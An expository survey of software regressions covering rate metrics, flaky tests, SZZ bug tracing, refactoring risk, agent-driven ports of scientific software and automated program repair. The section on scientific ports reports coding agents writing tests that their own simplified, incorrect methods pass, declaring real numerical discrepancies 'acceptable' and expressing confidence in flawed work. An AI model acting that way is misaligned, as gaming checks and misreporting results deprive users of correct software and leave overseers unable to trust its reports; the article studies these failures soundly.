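# Regressions in automated code modification and the reliability of automated AI research

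## What a regression is and how its rate is measured

A regression is a fault that a change introduces into software that worked before. Suppose a programmer speeds up the search box of an online shop, and customers with an accent in their name can no longer log in. Even if the new search is excellent, the log-in fault is a regression, because logging in used to work and an edit with another purpose broke it. Programmers have always had to deal with regressions, and much of software engineering exists to catch them early. Coding agents now make a growing share of these edits. A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits and runs code by itself to carry out a request.

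In automated AI research, AI agents propose machine learning experiments, write the code, run it or interpret the results, with little human help. The agent usually starts with an existing training script, data loader and scoring routine, changes some lines, and compares the new score with the old one. The next experiment starts from the changed code, so an unnoticed regression in the scoring routine would distort every later comparison. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites itself, is an extreme case. Test results determine which of the 245 versions of the agent in its archive ranks as the best. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) re-ran part of this archive in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*.

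### Tests and oracles

A test is a small program that runs part of the software on a chosen input and checks the output. A project's tests together form its test suite. Every test needs a test oracle, which determines whether the output is right. The oracle is usually an expected value that a programmer wrote down, such as 3 for the average of 2 and 4. It can also be a trusted older program whose output the new one has to match.

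Continuous integration means automatically running the test suite on every change that developers submit to the shared code. *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) describes how Google runs tests once before a change goes in, when a failure blocks the change, and again afterwards, when the results determine whether the project is ready for release. Finding a regression then seems to require only running the suite before and after the change and looking for tests that went from passing to failing.

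Benchmarks for coding agents include this comparison. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects. Each task pairs a reported issue with the human developers' fix, and the researchers ran the project's tests before and after that fix. Tests that switched from failing to passing, called fail-to-pass tests, check whether an agent resolved the issue. Those that passed both times are pass-to-pass tests, which show whether the agent broke something else. Every task has at least one fail-to-pass test, and a median of 51 further tests check existing behaviour.

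An agent's patch, meaning the set of edits it submits, succeeds only if all of these tests pass (*Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, 2026). A patch that never fixed the bug and a patch that fixed it but broke the log-in page therefore get the same headline score of zero. Measuring a regression rate requires counting the failures in the pass-to-pass results.

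### One patch, several rates

Suppose a project has 1,000 passing tests, and an agent submits one patch that breaks 3 of them. The regression rate can correctly be reported as 0.3% of tests (3 in 1,000) or 100% of patches (1 in 1).

The spread persists in a larger sample. Suppose agents produce 100 patches in 10 chains of 10. A chain is a sequence of requests, each carried out on the code that the previous one left. Each patch goes through the same 1,000 tests. One patch breaks 3 tests, and the others break none. In the table below, a commit is a change that developers have saved to the project's history, and production is the live version that users rely on.

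| Unit | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Test | newly broken tests ÷ tests run | 3 of 100,000 = 0.003% |
| Patch | patches that break at least one test ÷ all patches | 1 of 100 = 1% |
| Commit | commits that introduce a fault ÷ all commits | 1 of 200 = 0.5%, if each patch enters the history as two commits |
| Chain | chains with at least one regression ÷ all chains | 1 of 10 = 10% |
| Reverted change in production | changes that the team withdrew ÷ changes released | 1% if someone notices the fault and withdraws the patch, 0% if nobody does |

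Only some of these rates can be converted into one another. If each patch has the same chance *p* of causing a regression, independently of the others, the chance that a chain of *n* patches contains at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 5% chance per patch and 20 patches, that is 64%. Patches in a chain work on the same code, so they are not fully independent and the formula gives only a rough estimate. No formula converts between per-test and per-patch rates, because the result depends on how the broken tests cluster within patches.

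Published work uses most of these units. *WideSWE* (2026) pools the individual tests of all its repositories, so projects with larger test suites get more weight. *TensorBench* (2026) measures the share of patches that cause at least one regression. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) follows agents along chains. Comparing one paper's 2% with another's 30% is meaningless without knowing which unit each paper uses.

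The choice of unit can reverse a ranking. In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) gave a coding agent a map showing which tests depend on which files for 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-validated subset of SWE-bench. The regression rate per test fell from 6.08% to 1.82%, a reduction of 70%, but the rate per patch rose from 30.2% to 33.3%. The second rate rose because the agent submitted fewer patches overall, while the number of harmful ones barely changed (26 of 86 without the map, 25 of 74 with it and some further instructions).

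With the map, the agent broke 407 fewer tests overall, and two tasks account for 390 of that reduction. Without the map, it broke 562 tests, including 402 broken by its patches for these two tasks, which failed every pass-to-pass test they were run against. With the map, its patch for one of the tasks broke 12 tests, and it submitted no patch for the other. Alonso and colleagues prefer the rate by test because a patch that breaks 322 tests is worse than a patch that breaks one. That is often true, but the number of failing tests is a rough guide to severity because it depends on how many tests the developers wrote around the broken part. For example, a slightly wrong average may fail one test or none, while a misspelt import can fail a whole suite even though someone will notice it within a minute.

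### What a test-based rate misses and what it overcounts

A regression rate measured by tests leaves out damage to behaviour that no test exercises. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a case in seaborn, a Python plotting library, where a curve-fitting function mishandled missing values in its two inputs. The test for the repair used only data in which both inputs had missing values, and an incorrect patch from an IBM agent passed it. Tests of existing behaviour have the same kind of gap. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* counts 1,329 regressions, of which 78 (about 6%) broke none of the tests that guarded existing behaviour. Those 78 were found only because tests written for the new request happened to exercise existing behaviour too. The true share must be higher, since the count excludes faults that neither set of tests exercises.

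One way around this is to generate new tests, run them on the old and new versions, and compare the outputs. Most changes are supposed to alter the output, so identifying a regression also requires some record of what the developers intended. *Testora* (2025) uses the developers' own description of the change as the test oracle. It gives a language model this description, the code change and both outputs, and uses the model to classify the new output as intended or unintended. *DiffTestGen* (2026) applied this classifier to 70 proposed code changes in which only its own generated tests had exposed a difference. The classifier marked seven as regressions, and manual inspection confirmed five.

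Existing tests can also fail after a correct change. If developers decide that the shop should round prices up, a test that expects them to be rounded down will fail. SWE-bench avoids the obvious cases by counting a test as pass-to-pass only if it still passes after the human fix. But that test may still fail when an agent solves the problem in a different, legitimate way. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* attributes a third of all the failures it records, not just regressions, to suspected faults in the benchmark itself, such as tests stricter than the written request.

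Audits of the most popular benchmarks have found similar defects. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, were broken. Some tests rejected correct patches because they required details missing from the request, while others checked so little that incomplete patches passed. An earlier audit, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, found tests that reject correct solutions in at least 59.4% of the problems it examined, but these were problems that models often failed, which are probably more likely to have bad tests. The defects mostly concern the newly requested behaviour, so they cast more doubt on success rates than on regression rates.

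Flaky tests also inflate the count. A flaky test can pass on one run and fail on the next with the same code, for example because it depends on timing or a network connection. Micco reported that about 1.5% of all test runs at Google gave flaky results, and that almost 16% of tests were flaky to some degree. About 84% of the switches from passing to failing that Google saw after code was submitted involved a flaky test. By Micco's arithmetic, about 15 tests in a project with 1,000 will fail even though nothing is wrong. The patch in the worked example broke 3 tests, so someone who ran the suite once would see about 18 failures and could not tell which 3 the patch had caused. Google also found that about 63,000 of its 4.2 million tests, under 2%, had a flaky run in one week. This share is lower than the 16% probably in large part because it covers a shorter period.

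The usual remedy for flaky tests is to rerun them when they fail. At Google, a test marked as flaky reported a failure only after failing three times in a row, so a 15-minute test could take 45 minutes to report one. Rerunning can also hide a real fault that appears only intermittently. Parry (2023) points out that flaky tests can still indicate real problems in the code.

Flakiness is a serious objection to regression rates from live projects but a minor one to rates from benchmarks that run in well-sealed containers. Ding and colleagues repeated 1,929 evaluations from the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive three times each under normal conditions, and only two gave inconsistent results. A changed environment was more often the cause of a discrepancy. In 23 cases the repeated runs disagreed with the archived result, nine of them because a test needed a web page that the isolated container could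 not reach.

Test flakiness may grow as agents write more of the tests. Based on suspicious patterns in test code, *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) reports an average rate of possible flakiness of 0.435 for agent-written tests and 0.301 for human-written ones. These cases are unconfirmed, and *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) argues that test code often lacks the information needed to decide whether a test is flaky.

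### Tracing a bug back to its commit

Measuring the regression rate per commit usually requires another method, because few projects record every test's result at every commit, though they do record their bug fixes. In 2005 Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller proposed an algorithm, now called SZZ after their initials, that traces a bug fix back to the commit that introduced the bug.

1. Find the commits that fixed bugs, by matching the project's history against its bug tracker, the list in which people report faults.
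2. For each fix, list the lines of code that it deleted or altered.
3. For each of those lines, look up the most recent earlier commit that changed it. Git, the standard tool for recording code history, has a command for this called "blame".
4. Discard commits that came after the bug report, since they cannot ordinarily have caused a bug that someone had already reported. The commits that remain are the suspected culprits.

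Suppose a shop's program computes a discount on line 40. A commit in March introduces the wrong percentage there, and a developer corrects it in June. The blame command correctly traces the corrected line to the March commit. But if someone re-indented the whole file in April, that commit was the last to change line 40 before the fix, so the plain algorithm wrongly identifies it as the source of the bug. Later variants ignore layout changes. Other failures of the algorithm are harder to correct because the fix and the fault can be on different lines. If a program crashes on an empty value, the natural fix is to add a check above the faulty line, which leaves that line unchanged and gives the algorithm nothing to trace.

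Measuring how often SZZ is wrong requires knowing which commits actually introduced the bugs, and the developers who fixed the bugs are best placed to know. Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle*, searched 19.6 million commits for messages in which a developer names the commit that introduced the bug. After checking the results by hand, they tested nine versions of SZZ on 1,115 fixes. The original algorithm found 69% of the commits that developers had named (its recall). Only 42% of the commits it flagged were correct (its precision), or 39% without the date check in step 4. The best variant, which keeps only the latest suspect commit for each fix, reached 73% precision and 57% recall, giving an F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two) of 0.64.

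These errors affect any rate computed from SZZ's output. The number of commits SZZ flags, divided by the number that actually introduced bugs, equals recall divided by precision. For the original algorithm with the date check, that ratio is 0.69 ÷ 0.42, or about 1.6, so the algorithm would overstate the number of bug-introducing commits by about 60%. On the same fixes, the best variant would understate the number by about a fifth.

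A much larger test gave no better results. Since 2013, Linux kernel developers have labelled fixes with the commit that introduced the bug. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) ran six versions of SZZ on 76,046 of these pairs. Precision and recall were both between 0.40 and 0.60. More than 13% of the bug-introducing commits had no file in common with the fix. In one of them, a developer changed a constant that several files used but forgot to update one of those files, and the fix changed only that file.

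Falcão, Barbosa and colleagues (2020) reported a more favorable figure in *On Relating Technical, Social Factors, and the Introduction of Bugs*. Their SZZ implementation flagged 10,674 commits in eight Java projects as introducing bugs. Pairs of researchers, who were not developers on those projects, checked a sample of 922 by hand and judged 65% to be correctly flagged. They checked only flagged commits, so the figure doesn't measure how many bug-introducing commits SZZ missed.

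*Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could find the commit that introduced a bug. The agent received a repository and the bug's fix, with hints about the culprit removed from the fix's message. On 79 Java cases from Rosa and colleagues' collection, it reached an F1 score of 0.771, against 0.392 for the original SZZ. It hardly used the blame command. In about 80% of runs, it first read through the list of past commits and then opened the promising ones.

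The researchers also examined the 22 cases in which at least one of three runs disagreed with the recorded answer. The agent was wrong in six and the record was wrong in seven; the other nine were ambiguous or incomplete. After they corrected or dropped the doubtful cases, 67 remained and the score rose to 0.938. That score is probably somewhat too high, since they searched for other culprits only where the agent had disagreed with the record. The improvement over SZZ does not depend on the corrected score, but the evidence covers only one programming language.

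Better tracing does not solve two problems. The first is that these methods all start from a fix, so they miss latent defects, which are faults that nobody has noticed yet. Recent commits therefore look cleaner than old ones, which matters when agents wrote the recent commits. The second is that some bugs could plausibly be attributed to either of two commits. In four of the ambiguous cases, an earlier commit contained a dormant flaw and a later commit triggered it by using the code in a new way. The researchers ran the affected code on the same input at each stage, and in all four cases it worked until the later commit and failed after it. If a regression is a fault in behaviour that was previously correct, the later commit introduced it, even though the flawed line was older.

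## Refactoring and the bugs it introduces

Refactoring changes the structure of code and should leave its behaviour unchanged. Examples include splitting a long function into several short ones and giving a variable a clearer name. In most edits it is hard to tell a regression from an intended difference, but a pure refactoring has no intended differences in behaviour, so any that appear are regressions. The hard part is deciding which differences count and then finding them.

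### What has to stay the same

A refactoring that turns program P into P′ preserves behaviour if O(P(x)) = O(P′(x)) for every input x in a set X, where O stands for the effects an observer can see. The definition is exact only once someone has chosen X and O.

X might contain every input the program accepts, or only those that users send in practice. A test suite covers a much smaller set, the inputs its developers thought of. If the program is a library, which other people's programs call, X also includes calls that its developers have never seen. Renaming one of its public functions can break those programs even when every test in the project passes.

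O normally includes returned values, files written and errors raised, and leaves out running time and memory use. Log messages are a less clear case, because changing their wording is harmless unless another program reads the log. A program that uses random numbers can give different outputs on two runs of the same version, so its O has to be something more stable, such as an average over many runs.

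No algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two behave the same. The refactoring commands in code editors instead check preconditions, which are conditions on the source code under which a particular transformation should be safe. If a precondition fails, the editor warns the programmer or refuses to make the change.

Even a rename needs such a check. In the Java example below, `GuestOrder` is a subclass of `Order`, so it inherits the methods of `Order` (the functions that belong to that class).

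```java
class Order {
    int price;
    int discount() { return 0; }
    int total()    { return price - discount(); }
}

class GuestOrder extends Order {
    int possibleSaving() { return 5; }
}
```

The shop uses `possibleSaving()` only for a banner that shows guests how much members save, so a guest order with a price of 50 costs 50. Then a programmer renames `possibleSaving()` to `discount()` and updates the banner to match. The program still compiles, and the banner still shows 5. But the renamed method overrides the one in `Order`, so Java runs it whenever code calls `discount()` on a guest order. The call inside `total()` returns 5 instead of 0, and guests pay 45.

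A rename command can prevent this by checking that no parent class or subclass already has a method with the new name and the same parameters. But this check would block a safe rename if the `discount()` in `Order` were private, because Java would then treat the two methods as unrelated. It would also miss a program that looks up the method by a name stored in a settings file, where the error appears only when the program runs.

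Precondition checks protect only people who use these commands. According to *Assessing the Bug-Proneness of Refactored Code* (Ferreira, Arkoh and colleagues, 2025), developers often refactor by hand because they find the tools limited and inflexible. A coding agent that rewrites a file as plain text also bypasses the checks.

Ferreira and colleagues describe a case from Spring Boot, a Java framework. In October 2015 a developer moved nine lines out of a method into a new one, a refactoring called Extract Method, but did not pass the program's command-line arguments to the new method. Four months later a user reported that a configuration file no longer loaded after an upgrade, and traced the problem to the missing arguments. The developer had made the change while adding a feature. Commits that mix refactoring with other work are common, which makes it hard to tell how often the refactoring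 itself causes bugs.

### How often human refactoring causes bugs

In a Microsoft survey that Ferreira and colleagues cite, 76% of developers said that refactoring carries a risk of introducing bugs. Bavota and colleagues tried to measure that risk in 2012, using 12,922 refactorings in the Java projects Ant, ArgoUML and Xerces. They found the refactorings by comparing successive releases, and used SZZ to trace bug fixes back to the commits that introduced the bugs. If a refactoring and a bug-introducing commit changed the same file between the same two releases, they counted the refactoring as a cause. Many commits can lie between two releases, so the two changes may have been unrelated.

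They reported odds ratios, which divide the odds of a bug with refactoring by the odds without it, so 1 means no difference. The significant ratios ranged from 3.5 to 158, but the 158 came from a release with only two refactorings. In 49 of the 60 releases, the difference was not significant, probably because each contained too few refactorings. Refactorings that move code up or down a class hierarchy preceded bugs most often, which fits the example above, where the fault arose from inheritance.

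Eight years later, Di Penta, Bavota and Zampetti (2020), in *On the Relationship between Refactoring Actions and Bugs*, repeated the analysis on 103 Java projects and identified the exact commit of each refactoring. In Ant, 187 of 2,168 commits with a refactoring (8.6%) introduced a bug in a refactored file, while 288 of the 12,111 other commits (2.4%) introduced any bug, an odds ratio of 3.9. When the researchers counted only bugs whose later fix changed a refactored line, the 187 fell to 83 and the ratio to 1.6. In the 100 projects new to the study, the median ratio was 2.13 by file and 1.13 by line, and only 28 projects showed a significant difference by line. The line-based comparison somewhat favors refactoring commits, because it counts only their bugs on refactored lines but counts every bug in other commits.

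Commits with refactorings tend to be larger, and larger commits introduce more bugs whatever they contain. After adjustment for the number of lines added, commits with a refactoring still had 2.29 times the odds of introducing a bug that commits without one had.

The ratio varied a lot by type of refactoring. It was 2.07 for splitting off a new subclass and 1.44 for moving a method down into a subclass, but only 0.54 for renaming a method. It was 1.03 for moving a method up into a parent class, which the 2012 study had singled out as risky.

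All these figures depend on SZZ, so Di Penta and colleagues also checked a sample by hand. They took 384 cases in which a bug fix changed a line that an earlier refactoring had touched, and in which SZZ blamed the commit containing that refactoring. Two researchers judged each case, and they disagreed on 30% before discussing them. In the end they held the refactoring responsible in 147 cases (38%). The other 237 fell into three groups:

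- In 95, the refactoring or the fix was part of a commit that mixed several changes, often a huge one. The researchers could not identify the cause but agreed that the refactoring was an unlikely one.
- In 74, the same commit had introduced the bug, but on lines that the refactoring had not touched.
- In 68, the bug was older than the refactoring. A developer had, for instance, moved a faulty condition into a new class, and SZZ blamed the move because it was the last change to that line.

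Even 38% may be too high. In about a fifth of the 147 cases, the researchers could not find a specific bug in the refactored code, only a series of later changes that the refactoring seemed to have caused. In another 9%, the fix undid the refactoring. Clear bugs in refactored code made up the remaining 71%, or about 27% of the whole sample.

Applying the 38% share to Ant would reduce the 83 suspect commits to about 32, or 1.5% of all commits with a refactoring. This rough estimate leaves out bugs that nobody has fixed and bugs whose fix changed other lines.

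Two studies seem to point the other way. Falcão and colleagues found a lower risk in two of their eight projects, Elasticsearch and Netty, but they measured developers' histories rather than individual refactorings. A developer's next commit was less likely to introduce a bug if a larger share of their past commits had messages suggesting refactoring or redesign. For each standard deviation increase in that share, the odds fell by 9% in one project and 13% in the other. The other six projects showed no significant effect, and the researchers did not consider two projects enough to establish a tendency.

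Ferreira and colleagues followed 27,450 refactorings in 12 Java projects. Among pieces of code with signs of poor structure, those that had been refactored had lower odds of later containing a bug than those that had not. The odds ratio was 0.29 for single refactorings and 0.69 for groups of related ones. Most of the bugs entered the code well after the refactoring. When developers had mixed refactoring with other work, half of the bugs entered at least 16 changes later. A bug introduced by a later commit is not a regression from the refactoring, so the study is mainly evidence about how prone refactored code is to later bugs.

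The study's data are also noisy, since the researchers judged that only 35% of the 1,477 bug reports they checked described real bugs. The study does not settle whether mixed commits are riskier than pure refactorings. Its abstract describes code from mixed commits as often bug-prone, while its results section concludes that mixed refactorings are less bug-prone than pure ones. An earlier study of five projects, which Di Penta and colleagues summarise, found that mixed refactorings were riskier.

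The findings are compatible because the studies compare different things. A commit that contains a refactoring is more likely than others to introduce a bug, partly because it is larger and includes other changes. The refactored code may still be less prone to bugs than badly structured code that nobody touched. The manual check provides the best evidence here on the risk of the refactoring step itself, but it covers only Java projects and bugs that someone noticed and fixed.

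### When coding agents port scientific software

Coding agents now make much larger changes that are meant to preserve behaviour, including rewriting whole programs in another language. Scientific software is a good place to study this, because the new program's output can be checked against the old one's. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, a July 2026 field report from OpenAI by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, describes eight such projects, mostly from biology.

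The people who ran the projects wrote the case studies afterward. The editors did not reproduce every result, and OpenAI's own staff contributed three of the eight studies. Failed projects were also less likely to end up in the collection. The report therefore gives no regression rate, but its accounts of what went wrong are unusually detailed.

"The same behaviour" meant something different in each project, and the table gives its meaning in five of them. A read is a short stretch of genetic sequence from a sequencing machine.

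| Program | What the agents did | What had to match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HI.SIM, which simulates reads | sped up the existing C code | every byte of the output | identical |
| MHCflurry, which predicts which protein fragments immune cells can detect | moved a neural network from TensorFlow to PyTorch | predictions for 315 test cases, within a small tolerance | all matched |
| STAR, which finds where RNA reads belong in a genome | rewrote over 20,000 lines of C and C++ in Rust, as rustar-aligner | five properties of 10,000 yeast reads | 99.8% to 99.9% agreement |
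| hifiasm, which assembles genomes | sped up the existing C code | the order of reads in the assembly of a synthetic genome | matched |
| bayesm, a package of statistical models | rewrote selected models in Rust | estimated population averages, within 0.25 standard deviations | all within the limit |

A comparison can find errors only in the outputs it covers. The rustar-aligner comparison covered five properties, such as each read's position in the genome. Running the program inside a complete analysis pipeline revealed other errors. The new program added 33 to every quality score, which doubled the reported average quality, and it dropped some fields that a later program needed to estimate gene activity. Neither error affected the five properties. High agreement can also leave many differences in a large dataset. If 0.12% of reads differed in a human sample of 186 million, the size of one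 used in another of the projects, more than 200,000 reads would differ.

Agents on this project got stuck at about 90% agreement. Several bugs overlapped, so fixing one made the test results worse, and the agents then undid the fix. They made progress after the team let them add debugging output to both programs and follow single reads until the programs diverged. The team also had to tolerate worse scores along the way. One bug, which rarely affected the output, was a "greater than or equal to" where STAR has "greater than".

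The MHCflurry port is the closest of the eight to machine learning research. Two agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, took turns writing and reviewing nearly 10,000 changed lines. Networks that looked identical in TensorFlow and PyTorch gave different predictions, sometimes because the two libraries have different defaults, such as how a layer treats the edges of its input. The new code could load the old trained weights, so the team could compare predictions directly. If they had retrained the network, they could not have told a porting error from ordinary variation between training runs.

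One of the contributors, Sergey Feldman, had abandoned an attempt at the same port in 2025 after about 200 commits. He blames the models of the time, whose errors compounded too quickly, and thinks the port was practically impossible before Claude Opus 4.5 or an equivalent GPT model. The later agents still left many subtle errors, and people had to question and check their work at length.

### Plausible results that were wrong

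The clearest examples come from bayesm. GPT-5.2 ported the original models successfully with under five hours of human effort. The agents then added two extensions, and both had defects at first.

One extension was a pair of new samplers, which are algorithms that estimate a model's parameters by drawing many plausible values for them. These samplers should take large steps for parameters with a wide range of plausible values and small steps for the others. The agents had inverted the step-size calculation, so it did the opposite. The first tests still passed, because all the parameters in them had roughly the same range and another part of the algorithm compensated. The error appeared only in a model where one parameter's range was about nine times wider than the others'.

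One of the samplers had a second defect that biased its estimates of how parameters vary together. The averages were close to correct, and averages were all that the comparison covered. The team found the bias with simulation-based calibration, which needs no older program as a reference:

1. Draw a "true" parameter value from the model's starting assumptions.
2. Simulate data using that value.
3. Run the sampler on the data, and record where the true value ranks among the values it draws.
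4. Repeat hundreds of times. If the sampler is correct, every rank is equally likely.

Before the repair the ranks were tilted towards one end. After it they were spread about evenly, as they should be.

For the other extension, the agents rewrote an existing package called bayesm.HART. The new version's predictions had a correlation of 0.991 with the original's, but the averages for 11 of the 14 coefficients were off by more than the project's limit of 0.25 standard deviations. The original adjusts how strongly it pulls each coefficient's effects towards zero, while the agents had used one fixed value for all of them. A researcher could have published conclusions about individual coefficients from this version without noticing the error.

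In other cases, the problem was the agents' own judgement rather than too narrow a comparison. In RustQC, which combines 15 quality-control tools into one program, the agent usually noticed small numerical differences from the originals but declared them "scientifically valid" or "acceptable". The first version took days, and bringing its output into line with the old tools took another month. While building svb, a data compression library, an agent kept substituting simplified, incorrect methods and writing tests that those methods passed. The developer caught the substitutions by reading the code. OpenAI likewise notes in its announcement of the field report that agents often expressed confidence in work that contained clear errors.

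The exception was HI.SIM, where the agent built its own checks and worked with almost no human help after the first prompt. It had to reproduce the old output byte for byte, so it didn't have to judge which differences were acceptable. The edits were also small and local.

A failed check can mislead as well. HelixForge is a program that inserts known mutations into real genetic data so that researchers can test tools that search for mutations. One of its checks raised a false alarm because of how it sampled the data, and the agents responded by changing the program, which had not caused the problem. Early versions also mishandled overlapping mutations, producing genomes that looked plausible but were wrong. The team then made the program stop with an error whenever it could not insert a mutation safely.

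HelixForge also shows the limits of using an old program as the oracle. BamSurgeon, the standard tool for this task, leaves a detectable trace in nearly every read it edits, about 1,971 reads per run in the team's comparison. A perfect port would have reproduced that trace. The team used BamSurgeon as a reference but deliberately did not copy this behavior, and the new program left the trace in fewer than one read per run on average.

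## Automated program repair and patches that pass but are wrong

A bug fix has to change one behaviour without changing any others, and human developers often fail at this. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examined fixes for bugs that had reached users of Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes were incorrect and affected users. The share was 39% for concurrency bugs, which arise when parts of a program run at the same time and interfere with each other. Developers who had never touched the files before made 27% of the incorrect fixes.

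Capers Jones, a writer on software quality, gives a lower estimate. The blog post *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011) quotes him as estimating that about 7% of repairs contain a new defect, and that the share has exceeded 20% in very complex, badly structured programs. The estimates don't necessarily conflict, because Jones counts only repairs that add a defect, and operating systems are complex. A faulty fix also needs its own fix, which may be faulty too. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, studied cases where a commit that fixed one regression introduced another.

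### How search-based repair works

Automated program repair is software that writes bug fixes. One of the best-known tools from before language models is GenProg, which repairs programs written in C. It needs the faulty program and a test suite in which at least one test fails because of the bug. Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, describe how it works:

1. Run the tests and record which statements each one executes. Statements that run in a failing test are suspects, especially if no passing test runs them.
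2. Create a set of random patches that delete suspicious statements or insert copies of statements from elsewhere in the program.
3. Apply each patch, run the tests, and score the patch by how many it passes.
4. Pick patches at random, favouring high scores, then combine and mutate them to get a new set.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until a patch passes every test or time runs out. Remove any edits that the successful patch does not need.

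GenProg copies existing code because programs are repetitive, so the right code for one place may already exist in another. Its only information about what the program should do comes from the tests. In 2012 its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in real C programs.

### Plausible and correct patches

A plausible patch passes the available tests. A correct patch does what the developers intended, including in cases that the tests do not cover. Suppose an online shop accepts parcels of up to 30 kg, but a programmer typed 20:

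```python
def shipping_label(parcel):
    if parcel.weight > 20:
        raise ValueError("too heavy")
    return make_label(parcel)
```

The suite has two tests. The first expects a label for a 5 kg parcel, and it passes. The second expects a label for a 25 kg parcel, but it fails because the function raises an error. The correct patch changes the weight limit from 20 kg to 30 kg. A tool like GenProg cannot make that change unless the right line already exists elsewhere in the program, but it can delete the weight check. Both tests then pass, but the shop prints labels for 400 kg parcels, which is a regression because the function previously rejected them.

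*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the 414 GenProg patches behind the 2012 result. Only 110 were plausible, meaning that they passed the tests, and only 5 were correct. Those 5 fixed 2 of the 105 bugs. Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 had the same effect as deleting one piece of code or making the program return or exit early. Some removed important checks, which in libtiff, an image library, reopened a security hole through which a remote attacker could run code.

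The other 304 patches gave wrong results even on the inputs in the test suite. GenProg accepted them because the scripts that ran the tests were faulty. For libtiff, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error, and ignored its output. For PHP, a programming language, the test script was written in PHP and ran on the patched version, so a bad patch could crash the script in a way that GenProg counted as a pass.

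Qi and colleagues then added tests that exposed the wrong patches and ran GenProg again. It found 13 new patches, all wrong, for two of the bugs. After they added tests that exposed those too, it found none. Stronger tests stopped GenProg from producing wrong patches but didn't lead it to correct ones, probably because its edits could produce few of them. A later tool called SPR could in principle produce correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg's edits could produce only 3 of those patches.

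The researchers also built a tool called Kali that can only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg.

A simple model explains why the tests were a poor filter. Suppose a tool tries random patches, of which a fraction *c* are correct and a fraction *w* are wrong but pass the tests. If it stops at the first patch that passes, the chance that this patch is correct is *c* / (*c* + *w*). A longer search makes the tool more likely to find a passing patch, but does not make that patch more likely to be correct. That requires stronger tests, which lower *w*, or a better source of patches, which raises *c*. A test suite can therefore work well for human developers, who mostly write sensible patches, and fail for a tool that deletes code at random.

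### Repairs that break held-out tests

Smith and colleagues measured the damage using 998 faulty versions of six small C programs, which students had submitted as homework. Each program had two test suites. The course instructor wrote one from the assignment, and the researchers generated the other, mostly automatically, from a reference solution. The repair tool, GenProg, used only one suite to find a patch, and the researchers used the other to grade it.

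The median patch passed all of the instructor's tests but only 75% of the held-out ones. Patches were better when the tool had more tests. When the original program already passed most of its tests, GenProg tended to break about as much held-out behaviour as it repaired, and a similar tool, TrpAutoRepair, often made the program worse.

In one exercise, students had to write a program that returns the median of three numbers, and one student's program failed on (8, 2, 6). GenProg repaired it using the six generated tests. The second number was smaller than the first in only one of those tests, and there the third number happened to be the median. GenProg's patch made the program return the third number whenever the second was smaller than the first, which was enough to pass all six tests. On the instructor's tests, the patched program correctly returned 6 for (8, 2, 6), but it returned 8 for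 (6, 2, 8) and 2 for (8, 6, 2), both of which the student's version had got right.

These were tiny programs by beginners, so the percentages may not carry over to professional software. The students' own final versions also failed many held-out tests, and the difference between them and the tools' patches was not statistically significant.

### Language models and SWE-bench

Coding agents write far better patches than GenProg did. They can use the bug report and the surrounding code as well as test results. SWE-bench also hides the tests that decide the score, so an agent can't search for patches that pass them. But some systems use tests of their own. Agentless, for example, generates up to 40 candidate patches and a test to help choose between them. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) found that language-model systems still produce code that passes the tests they can see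 but fails the hidden ones.

The hidden tests can also be weak, because developers wrote them to check one particular fix. *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) compared the developers' fixes with 251 passing patches from SWE-agent running GPT-4, a leading system at the time. The researchers judged 32 patches incorrect and 37 incomplete, and found that another 9 changed different files or functions from the developers' fix. Together these make up 31% of the 251 patches. In 82 further cases, the bug report or its comments already contained the solution, which inflates the score but does not make the patch wrong.

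The 31% is probably too high, because a patch can be correct even if it changes a different file from the developers' patch. One of the paper's examples of an incorrect patch also looks doubtful. The agent reversed the keys of a Python dictionary, while the developers reversed the dictionary itself, and the paper describes the results as entirely different. But in current versions of Python, looping over a reversed dictionary gives its keys in reverse order, so the two patches should behave alike.

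Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers edited as part of their fix, so it can miss damage elsewhere. When the researchers ran all of the developers' tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed.

The researchers then used a language model to write tests on which the agent's patch and the developers' fix behaved differently. They found such tests for 29.6% of the passing patches. A patch that behaves differently can still be correct, because the bug report may allow several solutions. The researchers inspected 77 of the differing patches and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. From this they estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, and that these patches had raised the agents' scores by around 6 percentage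 points.

One of the wrong patches resembles GenProg's deletions. In SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, creating a point with automatic evaluation switched off raised a false error about imaginary coordinates. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. Ordinary points then worked, but the library also accepted points with imaginary coordinates, which the old code had rejected.

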